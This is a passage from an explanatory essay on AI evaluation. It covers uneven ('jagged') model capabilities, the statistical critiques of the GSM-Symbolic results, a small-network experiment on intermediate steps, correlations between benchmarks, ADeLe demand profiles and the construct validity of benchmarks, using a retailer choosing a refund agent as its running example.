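Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute how much those results prove. Fifty versions of one problem are not fifty independent tests, because a model that finds the original difficult will probably find its variants difficult too. They therefore used a statistical model that gives each problem its own level of difficulty:

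log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*V* + *u*.

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *V* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and *u* adjusts for the particular problem. If new versions are harder for a model, β₁ is negative. Długosz and colleagues repeated the test on 20 models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight.

They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which accounted for the significant result in four of the eight. Some models may have been worse at arithmetic with large numbers. For five of the eight, the effect disappeared under all four alternative prompts that Długosz and colleagues tried, two of which asked for a short computer program instead of a worked answer.

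This is a strong reply to the claim that changing names and numbers exposes a general failure of reasoning. It does not prove that the other 12 models were unaffected, because with only 100 original problems, a small but real drop may not be statistically significant. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models and the problems with irrelevant details, so their analysis does not challenge the kiwi result.

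Newer models seem to handle such details better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the text contained distractions. The stronger models also handled most changes in wording and format.

But school arithmetic is now easy for leading models, and easy tests can hide a weakness, as they did with o1's sorting. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) altered harder competition problems by renaming variables, adding plausible but irrelevant facts, or moving the same mathematics to another setting. It gives examples in which leading models became less accurate. These examples show that the weakness persists, but they aren't a representative sample, so they don't show how common it is.

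A wrong answer to an altered problem does not prove that a model relied on a shortcut. Schoolchildren may also subtract the small kiwis from the total, because their textbooks rarely include irrelevant numbers. To show jaggedness in the strict sense, researchers would have to give people the same altered problems and find that their accuracy drops less than the model's.

### The two-layer experiment

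Researchers studying a large model seldom know which intermediate results a task requires or whether the model has worked them out. Tsiokos (2026) avoided this problem in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* by inventing a game with known steps and training small networks to play it.

In each round, the network receives a board of four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots. The game's lower layer is adding up the weight in each slot. The upper layer is predicting what kind of board comes next, for which only slot 1 matters. With weights measured in twelfths, a board is low if its slot-1 total is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral otherwise.

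A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the mode is off, the next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼. When it is on, the probabilities are ¼, ¼ and ½. Predicting the next board well therefore requires knowing the current board's category and remembering some earlier ones. The totals in the other four slots are irrelevant.

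Tsiokos first trained networks on the predictions alone. Their average error was tiny, at no more than 0.0003 bits (a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct ones), when the passing mark was 0.01. But they failed badly on some sequences of boards that Tsiokos constructed as tests. The measure of error for these was the total variation distance between the correct probabilities *p* and the predicted ones *q*:

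TV = ½ Σ|*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|.

The worst errors were about 0.25, well above the limit of 0.02. The probabilities for the "on" and "off" modes differ by exactly ½(¼ + 0 + ¼) = 0.25, so the worst predictions were about as wrong as if the network had used the probabilities for the wrong mode.

Tsiokos used probes to test what the networks had learned about the lower layer. Probes are simple classifiers that try to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. A probe could read the slot-1 total on 26% to 37% of boards before training and on 97% to 98% afterwards. For the four irrelevant slots, the figure fell from an average of 30% to between 5% and 10%. In a version of the game that required all five slots, probes could read every total on 88% to 95% of boards.

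A successful probe does not show that a network calculates a total exactly or uses it. Tsiokos tested for exact calculation by training networks to report the totals as well as make predictions. The networks got all five totals right on 79% to 84% of the 24,435 possible boards. But their predictions often reflected the wrong category for a board, even when the total they reported put it in the correct one.

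Tsiokos then connected the reported totals to the part of the network that made the predictions. Misreadings fell sharply, which suggests that useful information had been present but had not reached the prediction. In another comparison, Tsiokos supplied exact totals, either with a separate input for each possible value or as a fraction. The table gives the number of misread boards in each of three training runs.

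| Comparison | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reported totals disconnected, then connected | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| Exact totals as separate inputs, then as fractions | 0, 0, 2 | 317, 121, 10 |
| Training on random outcomes, then on exact probabilities | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |

Tsiokos tested whether a network keeps what it has learned by taking one that calculated every total correctly and training it further on predictions alone. After one update, it got all the totals right on only 13, 2 and 11 of 128 test boards in the three runs. When Tsiokos kept the prediction training from changing the part that calculated totals, the totals all stayed correct.

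None of these changes fully solved the problem. Even with exact totals supplied as separate inputs, only one of three runs in the final set of experiments met every criterion. Tsiokos also tried swapping the internal activity for one slot between two boards, to see whether the prediction would change with it. The swaps disturbed other slots too, so Tsiokos could not tell from this test whether the network was using the total.

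The experiment makes it harder to attribute all unevenness to gaps in training data, the cause in an economic model by Gans. The connected and disconnected networks were trained on identical data, as were the networks with different forms of input. Extra training on boards near the cutoffs, where most misreadings occurred, did not consistently correct these errors.

It is unclear how far this result applies to large models. Tsiokos used recurrent networks with about 40,000 parameters, three runs for each condition and one family of games. Large language models have a different design, far more parameters and training on many tasks. That breadth could make their intermediate skills more even, as happened when the game required all five slots. The work is a preprint, and its single author developed the theory behind the game. Tsiokos calls the extension to larger systems "a test to run", which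 seems right. The result shows that these failures can occur in a network, but not how often they cause trouble in a commercial model.

### Whether scale smooths capabilities

People who expect unevenness to fade can point to how quickly some weaknesses have shrunk. Scores on ClockBench have risen quickly, and stronger models no longer fail at school arithmetic because of distractions that caused older models to fail. Toner describes two other versions of this view. Some people expect AI systems that can fully replace a remote worker, while others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its own remaining weaknesses.

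More data should help most where the problem is a shortage of examples, as it may be with clocks. It will help less with the tendency to give likely answers, because some sequences of words will always be rarer than others. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that run ordinary computer code, which could decode a cipher exactly, however unusual the message. This would make the system's capabilities more even without changing the model.

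Developers are also trying to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code. *RLPR* (2025) replaces the answer checker with the probability that the model assigns to a reference answer, so training can cover questions that have no checking program. But someone still has to supply the reference answer, and a question about which business strategy to choose may not have one.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that scale alone will even out capabilities. They treat training as a limited resource and prove, within their theoretical model, that favouring one capability can hold back others unless the capabilities support each other. A larger model with the same narrow objective may therefore remain uneven, while training aimed at neglected capabilities could revive them. How much this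 result matters in practice depends on how much real tasks overlap. Yin's results suggest that conversation and mathematics overlap considerably, at least in small models.

OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever is more pessimistic. Quoted in The Yale Review, he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and calls the problem fundamental. If he is right, users will keep finding other gaps even as developers close the ones they notice. Mathur and colleagues provide some support for this in their work on scientific idea generation, where stronger models owed much of their higher average to bursts of ideas on certain questions. Combining several models gave better results than using any one of them, so a system can make up for some of the unevenness of its parts.

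Toner's case for lasting jaggedness is more modest than Sutskever's. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but expects capabilities to arrive at very different times. Besides slow feedback and missing context, her reasons include physical work and settings where opponents try to deceive the system. A shop that uses AI to pay refunds to strangers faces such opponents, unlike a scientist using it with trusted colleagues.

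The evidence favours Toner's view over the expectation that scale will remove all the unevenness. Developers can often fix a weakness quickly once they have noticed it and can generate examples with known answers. The retailer can therefore reasonably hope that a newer agent will read receipts better, but it has much less reason to expect a larger model to know the shop's unwritten exceptions or resist a practised fraudster.

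## How far one capability predicts another

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others, even when the benchmarks cover different subjects. This seems to contradict an assumption behind the case for testing a system in its intended use, which is that success on one task is weak evidence of success on a different one.

### Evidence for a general capability

The AI research organisation Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Epoch AI also grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A coding benchmark therefore tends to agree with a mathematics benchmark almost as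 well as with another coding benchmark. Some pairs may have had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

Psychologists find a similar pattern in people. Someone with strong verbal skills tends to have a good memory, and scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. A general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

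Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. They took March 2024 data on 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates that could distort the results, leaving 591. Across 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, they found strong evidence of positive correlations and a general factor. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns to size. Two less strictly filtered samples gave very similar results. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects something like intelligence or only accumulated expertise.

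The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this agreement between benchmarks to give each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 2, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

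Researchers can use the formula to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. That is a good result for one number per model, although fitting scores already in the data is easier than predicting new ones. Ho and colleagues admit that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity.

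### A test on the models of July 2026

Much of this evidence comes from older models and academic tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied a July 2026 leaderboard that also includes "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. The leaderboard's independent operator, Artificial Analysis, tests every model with the same harness.

Zhu kept 421 configurations with scores on enough of twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. Zhu's main tests use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve. Four of the benchmarks were economic, and two, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, belong to the same family as the simulated shop in τ-bench.

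Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.79, compared with the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found among older models. Zhu then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between tests. Before the analysis, Zhu fixed four hypotheses, including a two-part one about release date, and the result each would need to pass.

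| Hypothesis | Required result | Actual result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Passed |
| That factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | 0.505 | Passed |
| Adjusting for release date weakens it | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Failed |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor remains after adjusting for date | Only one factor remains | Failed |
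| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Gain reliably above zero, overall and on most economic benchmarks | Small gain overall and on three of four | Passed with linear methods |

Common variance is the variation that the benchmarks share. Zhu calculated the 74.5% by dividing common variance among three factors, although the statistical rule in the plan supported only one. With a single factor, that factor's share would be 100% by definition. By a simpler measure, one weighted sum of the twelve scores accounts for 79.4% of all the variation between the 96 configurations.

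We can conclude little from the failed test on release date. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 5.3-point rise in the factor's share to a 32.7-point fall, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24.1 points, which would have passed the test.

Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the hidden ones. Using three factors instead raised this to 80.8% and reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. Squared error fell by 0.037 squared standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The estimated gain for τ²-Bench was positive, but its interval included zero. The average did better than the factors with methods based on decision trees, but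 those methods predicted less accurately overall.

This small gain does not show that paid work requires a special ability, because the three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by slightly more, an average of 0.048. The factors seem to capture something about models that any single average leaves out. The prediction task was also easier than a buyer's, because Zhu hid one economic benchmark but could still use the other three. Academic tests alone might predict economic scores less well.

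Zhu recommends two tests for new benchmarks. The first removes the effect of release date from every score and checks whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. The second hides the new benchmark's scores and checks whether several factors predict them better than one average does. Passing both suggests that the benchmark measures something distinct. Passing only the prediction test suggests that it shares with existing benchmarks some structure that an average misses, and failing both suggests that it mostly measures general progress again. The tests are easy to run because they need only scores and release dates, but they cannot establish that a benchmark predicts performance in a job.

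### Ranking models and judging one model

High correlations help a buyer rank models. They say much less about how well any one model will do a new task.

Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on task A and 10, 15 and 20 on task B. The correlation between the two tasks is exactly 1, but the model that scores 90 on A still fails at B four times out of five. A correlation measures whether models that are above average on A are also above average on B. It does not depend on how high the two averages are, and much of what people call jaggedness is a gap between those averages.

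In this example, we could predict B perfectly from A with the formula B = A/2 − 25, but we know the formula only because someone has tested models on B. Nobody has tested any model on the retailer's refund records, so the retailer has no such formula, however strongly public benchmarks correlate with each other.

Real models can show the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on both the AIME mathematics contest and ClockBench, but still got most of the clock questions wrong.

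Factor analysis misses shared weaknesses for a similar reason. The ADeLe Team, researchers who propose a different evaluation method, points out that an ability produces no factor if all the models have it or all lack it, because there are then no differences between models to explain. A single factor perfectly describes the differences between the three models in the example above, yet all three are very uneven. The team therefore goes too far when it argues that it is inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that they are jagged.

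When the correlation between two benchmarks is below 1, a model's rank on one can also differ from its rank on the other. Suppose scores are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average model. If benchmarks A and B have a correlation of *r*, a model that scores *a* on A has an expected score of *ra* on B. Its actual score varies around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

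If scores on benchmarks A and B have a correlation of 0.79, a model one standard deviation above average on A has an expected score 0.79 standard deviations above average on B. The standard deviation around that expected score is √(1 − 0.79²) = 0.61, so the 95% range is 0.79 ± 1.96 × 0.61, or about −0.4 to 2.0. The model could be slightly worse than average on B or one of the best. If the average score on B were 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the range would be about 44% to 80%. Roughly one such model in ten would be below average on B. With Epoch's median correlation across categories, 0.68, about one in six would be.

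### Why mixing old and new models raises correlations

Even these calculations are probably too optimistic for someone choosing between current models. A model from 2019 will lose to a model from 2025 on almost any test, so a sample with both will produce high correlations between tests, whatever they measure. Epoch AI gives the example of the time-horizon tests from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Epoch's data for those tests run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Its data for another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, cover only models released since December 2024, and Epoch expects model rankings to differ more between benchmarks in such a narrow window.

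A simple formula gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose that release date accounts for a share *s* of the variation on both benchmarks, and that the remaining differences between models have a correlation of *w*. The overall correlation is then

*r* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*w*.

If *s* is 0.5, close to what Zhu found for the general factor, an overall correlation of 0.79 implies a *w* of only 0.58. Among models of the same age, one that scores one standard deviation above average on A would then score below average on B about 24% of the time.

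Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. All ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.71, but the share of variation that a single component explained fell from 90% to 77%. Some of the trend is real progress, since newer models are usually better. But a retailer choosing between models released in the same few months gets most of that progress with any of them, so the remaining differences are the ones that matter to its choice.

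### Signs of specialisation

Some of the remaining differences follow a pattern. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component of the scores accounts for about half of the variation, and every benchmark listed for it has a positive weight. A much smaller component gives positive weights to tasks that agents do with software and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. Epoch calls this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

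This component is only borderline significant, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores to calculate it. Ho and colleagues found something similar in the errors of their one-number formula. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The two analyses support each other less than they seem to, because both use Epoch's collection of benchmark results.

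Epoch AI suggests two explanations for why one component is so dominant. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

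If the deep explanation is right, a model's progress on public benchmarks should carry over to the retailer's refunds, but if the contingent one is right, it may carry over only to the extent that developers trained the model on similar work. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. The experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest a mixture, since training a small model on conversation improved its mathematics, but training it on mathematics improved its conversation much less. A task unlike anything in a model's training would be a good test of the two explanations, if outsiders could identify one.

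Krakauer tested whether the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. He grouped models by release period and measured how much of the variation in their scores on four benchmarks a single component explained. The share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven released between April and September 2024, and 64% for four released later. The last drop coincided with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1, which do especially well on hard mathematics and science.

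Four models are far too few to establish a decline, and Krakauer describes his results as provisional. When he added models one at a time without dropping older ones, the share stayed above 90%. Zhu's 96 configurations, most of them probably newer, also had a dominant component, although Zhu used different benchmarks and the percentages are not directly comparable.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and examined the correlations that were left. Competition mathematics correlated positively with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. Most other pairs had negative correlations, which he interprets as specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. The subtraction itself produces some of these negative correlations, because a model that is above its expected level on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks,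 the average remaining correlation must be about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positive pairings are more interesting than the negative correlations, but they come from only 19 models.

Specialisation is easier to see in individual items, because two models can both score 80% and fail on different questions. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on each item of 16 benchmarks. They estimated the accuracy of a perfect selector, which gives each item to the model most likely to get it right. They corrected this estimate for chance, because a simple calculation would reward models that got lucky in their ten runs.

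On many items, the model with the best overall score was not the best choice. A perfect selector, which picks the best model for each item, made 53.7% fewer errors on average than the best single model on each benchmark. On MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations, it raised accuracy from 70.5% to 86.4%.

The 53.7% figure makes the models look more complementary than they are, because it weights easy and hard benchmarks equally. On one set of simple programming problems, a rise from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as an 80% cut in errors. Average accuracy across all the benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which cuts errors by about 36%. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 2.0, access to all 21 models raised accuracy only from 40.8% to 49.0%, so the models must fail many of the same tasks. A real selector would do worse than a perfect one, since it would have to predict which model will succeed.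 Most of the team work at Martian, a company that builds software for choosing between models.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

A more direct way to predict success on a new task is to compare what the task requires with what the model can do. ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels") does this by rating tasks and models on the same scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

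ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person, because both can make a task harder without requiring extra skill. Each scale runs from 0, where the task makes no demand of that kind, to 5 and above.

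A well-known psychological puzzle illustrates the ratings. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To work out that Sally will look in the basket, a person has to recognise that she wrongly believes the marble is still there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each item. These levels correlated with GPT-4o's ratings at 0.86 on average. This is good agreement, but GPT-4o could still misjudge what makes items hard for other models.

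A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues estimate it by selecting items on which no other demand is higher, then fitting a curve to the success rate at each level. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, so it would usually succeed at level 3 and usually fail well above level 5.

Unlike average accuracy, this ability estimate does not depend on how many hard items a benchmark contains. Llama answered 62% of the selected science items correctly. If someone repeated the level 5 items 500 times, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3.

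The 18 abilities form a profile that evaluators can compare with the demands of a task. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the second demand is well above its ability on that scale. Comparing the averages would lead to the opposite prediction, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25.

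For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor uses an item's 18 demand levels and how hard the answer is to guess. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed. Random predictions score about 0.5, and perfect ordering scores 1.

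The ADeLe Team reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's success on new items from tasks in the predictor's training data, and 0.85 on items from tasks outside it. For o1, the figures were 0.85 and 0.81. Across all 15 models, the results on tasks outside the training data ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. The demand ratings also predicted success on these tasks better than methods that used the items' text directly.

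These results are good evidence that performance on a new task is partly predictable, but the predictions could still often be wrong. With an AUROC of 0.81, the predictor would put about one in five pairs of items in the wrong order. The unseen tasks came from published benchmarks with answers that evaluators could mark, and real refund requests may differ from them in ways the scales do not measure. The first version of ADeLe covers only text, and its 15 models are now well out of date. The ADeLe Team is asking other researchers to help build newer versions for current models and agents.

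### From demand profiles to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, adapt the method to deciding which work to give to AI. They compare a model to a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is a better guide to her next jump than knowing she cleared 85% of past attempts, because the percentage depends on how high the bars were.

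Prunty and colleagues began with 18 capabilities and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate the demands of about 19,500 benchmark items. The team dropped two capabilities because the models' ratings on them did not agree. Many of the others tended to appear together in the same items, and the team merged them into eight.

Their statistical model has to assume how capabilities combine. If strengths make up for weaknesses, a model's chance of success depends on the average gap between its capabilities and the task's demands. If every capability is essential, the largest shortfall matters most. Prunty and colleagues use a formula close to the second assumption:

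*z* = α − ln[(1/*K*) Σe^−*m*ₖ].

Here *m*ₖ is the model's capability minus the task's demand on capability *k*, *K* is the number of capabilities the task requires, and α is a constant. The chance of success is σ(*z*). Suppose an agent exceeds a refund task's demands by 3 on both language and factual knowledge but falls 2 short on planning. If α is 0, the formula above gives a 29% chance of success, whereas averaging the three gaps would give 79%.

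This choice affects how much strong capabilities can reassure a buyer, and the evidence for it is limited. Prunty and colleagues chose the formula because it recovered the known abilities of simulated agents well, but they had used the same formula to generate the simulated results. This check therefore cannot show that real work follows the formula.

They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI and found that all six had very similar strengths and weaknesses. Language, factual knowledge and social understanding were the strongest capabilities, while planning actions and reasoning about objects were among the weakest. The differences between capabilities were much larger than the differences between systems. This resembles the example with tasks A and B, where every model has the same large gap and the general ranking hides it. The size of the gaps is uncertain, however, because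 a level 4 demand for language may not be as hard as a level 4 demand for planning.

Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of job. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their role and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five capabilities it needed most. Prunty and colleagues combined these weights with the AI profiles to score how suitable each AI system was for each activity.

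This score loses some of the advantage of the high-jump approach because the employees said how much each capability matters to an activity, but not what level of it the activity requires. An activity could depend mainly on arithmetic and still need nothing harder than addition. The score can therefore help an organisation compare activities or systems, but it is not a probability of success. Prunty and colleagues have not yet validated it on real tasks and recommend using it to choose what to pilot.

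### The claim that survives

When models are ranked against each other, one capability predicts another fairly well. A model that beats its competitors on one benchmark will probably beat most of them on another, though less reliably when all the models were released around the same time.

A high score on one task is weak evidence that a model will do a different task well enough to be useful, unless the user also knows how similar models perform on the second task or what that task demands. A retailer choosing a model to handle refund requests can reasonably use a general index to reduce a long list of models to three or four. It could then rate a sample of its requests by what they demand of a model and concentrate its testing on those that are unusually long, unlike anything in public benchmarks, or dependent on a capability in which all the candidates are weak.

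## Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure

When the retailer reads that a model scored 90% on a reasoning benchmark, it learns what share of the benchmark's questions the model answered correctly. It learns about the model's reasoning only if the benchmark has enough construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

### Construct validity in psychological testing

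The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain that the committee distinguished four types of validity. Predictive and concurrent validity both rely on a criterion, an independent measure of what the tester wants to know. For example, an employer could give applicants a typing test and correlate their scores with how fast they type at work a year later. Content validity means that the tasks in a test fairly represent the tasks of interest. Construct validity, the committee's main innovation, matters for qualities such as anxiety, where no single criterion can settle whether the test is right.

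Cronbach and Meehl proposed defining such a quality by how it should relate to other things. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) applies their idea to reasoning. Psychological theory predicts that people who reason well will be good at continuing number sequences and tend to have good working memory, but won't be more emotionally intelligent than others. If test scores follow this pattern, they support both the test and the theory. If they don't, either one could be wrong.

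Later psychologists disagreed about what validity requires. In 1989 Samuel Messick shifted attention to the conclusions people draw from scores, so a test could be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. Denny Borsboom argued in 2004 that a test is valid only if the quality it measures exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers Borsboom's standard too demanding for language models, since nobody has found a general reasoning mechanism inside one. He also thinks Messick's approach does too little to clarify what "reasoning" means. That is a fair complaint from a researcher designing a benchmark, but Messick's approach suits the retailer better because the retailer already has a particular conclusion in mind.

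A benchmark's makers need to define the quality they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it, use a score that reflects it, and draw conclusions no wider than the definition, tasks and score allow.

Whether a result holds in the setting of use is a separate question, called external validity. A benchmark could accurately measure how well an agent applies a written policy without predicting how the agent will do in the shop, and a score might predict success there even though nobody knows what it measures.

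### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark papers meet these requirements. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024, to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened the titles and abstracts, leaving 522 papers, and human reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. In a check on 50 papers, GPT-4o mini kept eight of the nine that a person would have kept and two that a person would have rejected.

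A team of 29 experts answered the same questions about each paper, covering its definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. Most papers had one main reviewer, but two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46. The table shows how closely the two agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
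| The paper explicitly defines the quality | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| Experts dispute the definition (among papers that give one) | 47.8% | 0.32 |
| The paper compares its results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 0.22 |
| The paper includes a human baseline | 32.4% | 0.61 |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% | No figure |
| The paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 0.31 |
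| The claims match the scope of the definition | 96% | 0.85 |

The figure for statistical comparison means that most papers ranked models without showing that the differences were larger than chance would produce. The figures for definitions and validity are much less certain than they look. Two reviewers judging whether a paper defined the quality it was measuring gave the same yes-or-no answer only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Either the papers were unclear or the reviewers understood the question differently.

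The standard for evidence of validity was also fairly low, since a paper could meet it by explaining that its tasks came from real programming work. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but most of that figure comes from 119 benchmarks that reviewers already considered realistic, and only 23 papers made an actual comparison, according to the appendix.

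Surprisingly, 96% of papers kept their claims within their own definitions, though critics often accuse benchmark makers of overselling. If the reviewers were right, most exaggeration comes from vague definitions or from other people reusing the scores later.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites this review and concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence of it. This conclusion is too strong, because a test can be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is. The review also leaves out everything published after 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

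Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the quality precisely, say what the definition excludes, and measure any separate parts separately.
2. Measure only that quality. If a task requires a strict answer format, for example, test separately whether models can produce the format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the full range of the quality.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
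5. Prepare for test answers to leak into training data, for instance by keeping some items secret.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, and report the uncertainty in their scores.
7. Analyse errors to find out whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the quality.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity by explaining every step from the definition to the final claims.

The AIME mathematics contest shows why the choice of tasks matters. Contestants cannot use calculators, so the problem setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made from AIME problems is therefore a poor test of how a model handles awkward numbers. Of the papers in the review, 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues accept that few benchmarks will satisfy every item on their checklist, and they ask benchmark makers to explain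 any items they skip.

### GSM8K as a test of reasoning

GSM8K, on which the GSM-Symbolic variants are based, is a set of school arithmetic word problems. Its makers say it is useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. Bean and colleagues use it to illustrate their recommendations.

The GSM8K paper defines fairly well what the benchmark measures. It specifies problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic and attributes their difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but it doesn't say how much comes from each. Bean and colleagues suggest rating every problem for both skills, much as ADeLe rates tasks by what they demand.

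The tasks represent school arithmetic well, since the writers worked from varied prompts and other people checked the problems, but they represent reasoning much less well. The theory of human abilities that Freiesleben recommends as a starting point also counts continuing sequences, drawing conclusions from logical premises, and searching for a plan as reasoning. When a test leaves out important parts of what it is supposed to measure, psychologists call the problem construct underrepresentation.

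The scoring rule compares only the final answer with the correct one, so a model can lose the mark by multiplying incorrectly after working out what to multiply, or gain it by remembering a leaked answer. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator, but other testers may not, so published scores may not be comparable. Bean and colleagues propose letting models answer with an expression that software then evaluates, such as 44 + 58 + 2 × 44 for the kiwi problem.

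If we can rule out leaked answers, a high score shows that a model can read a short problem, work out the steps and carry them out. These skills are relevant to calculating a partial refund. The score does not show that the model could spot a contradiction in the retailer's policy or plan a week of deliveries, although people often expect both from a good reasoner. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model might be bad at reading, reasoning, arithmetic or putting its answer in the required form.

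### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

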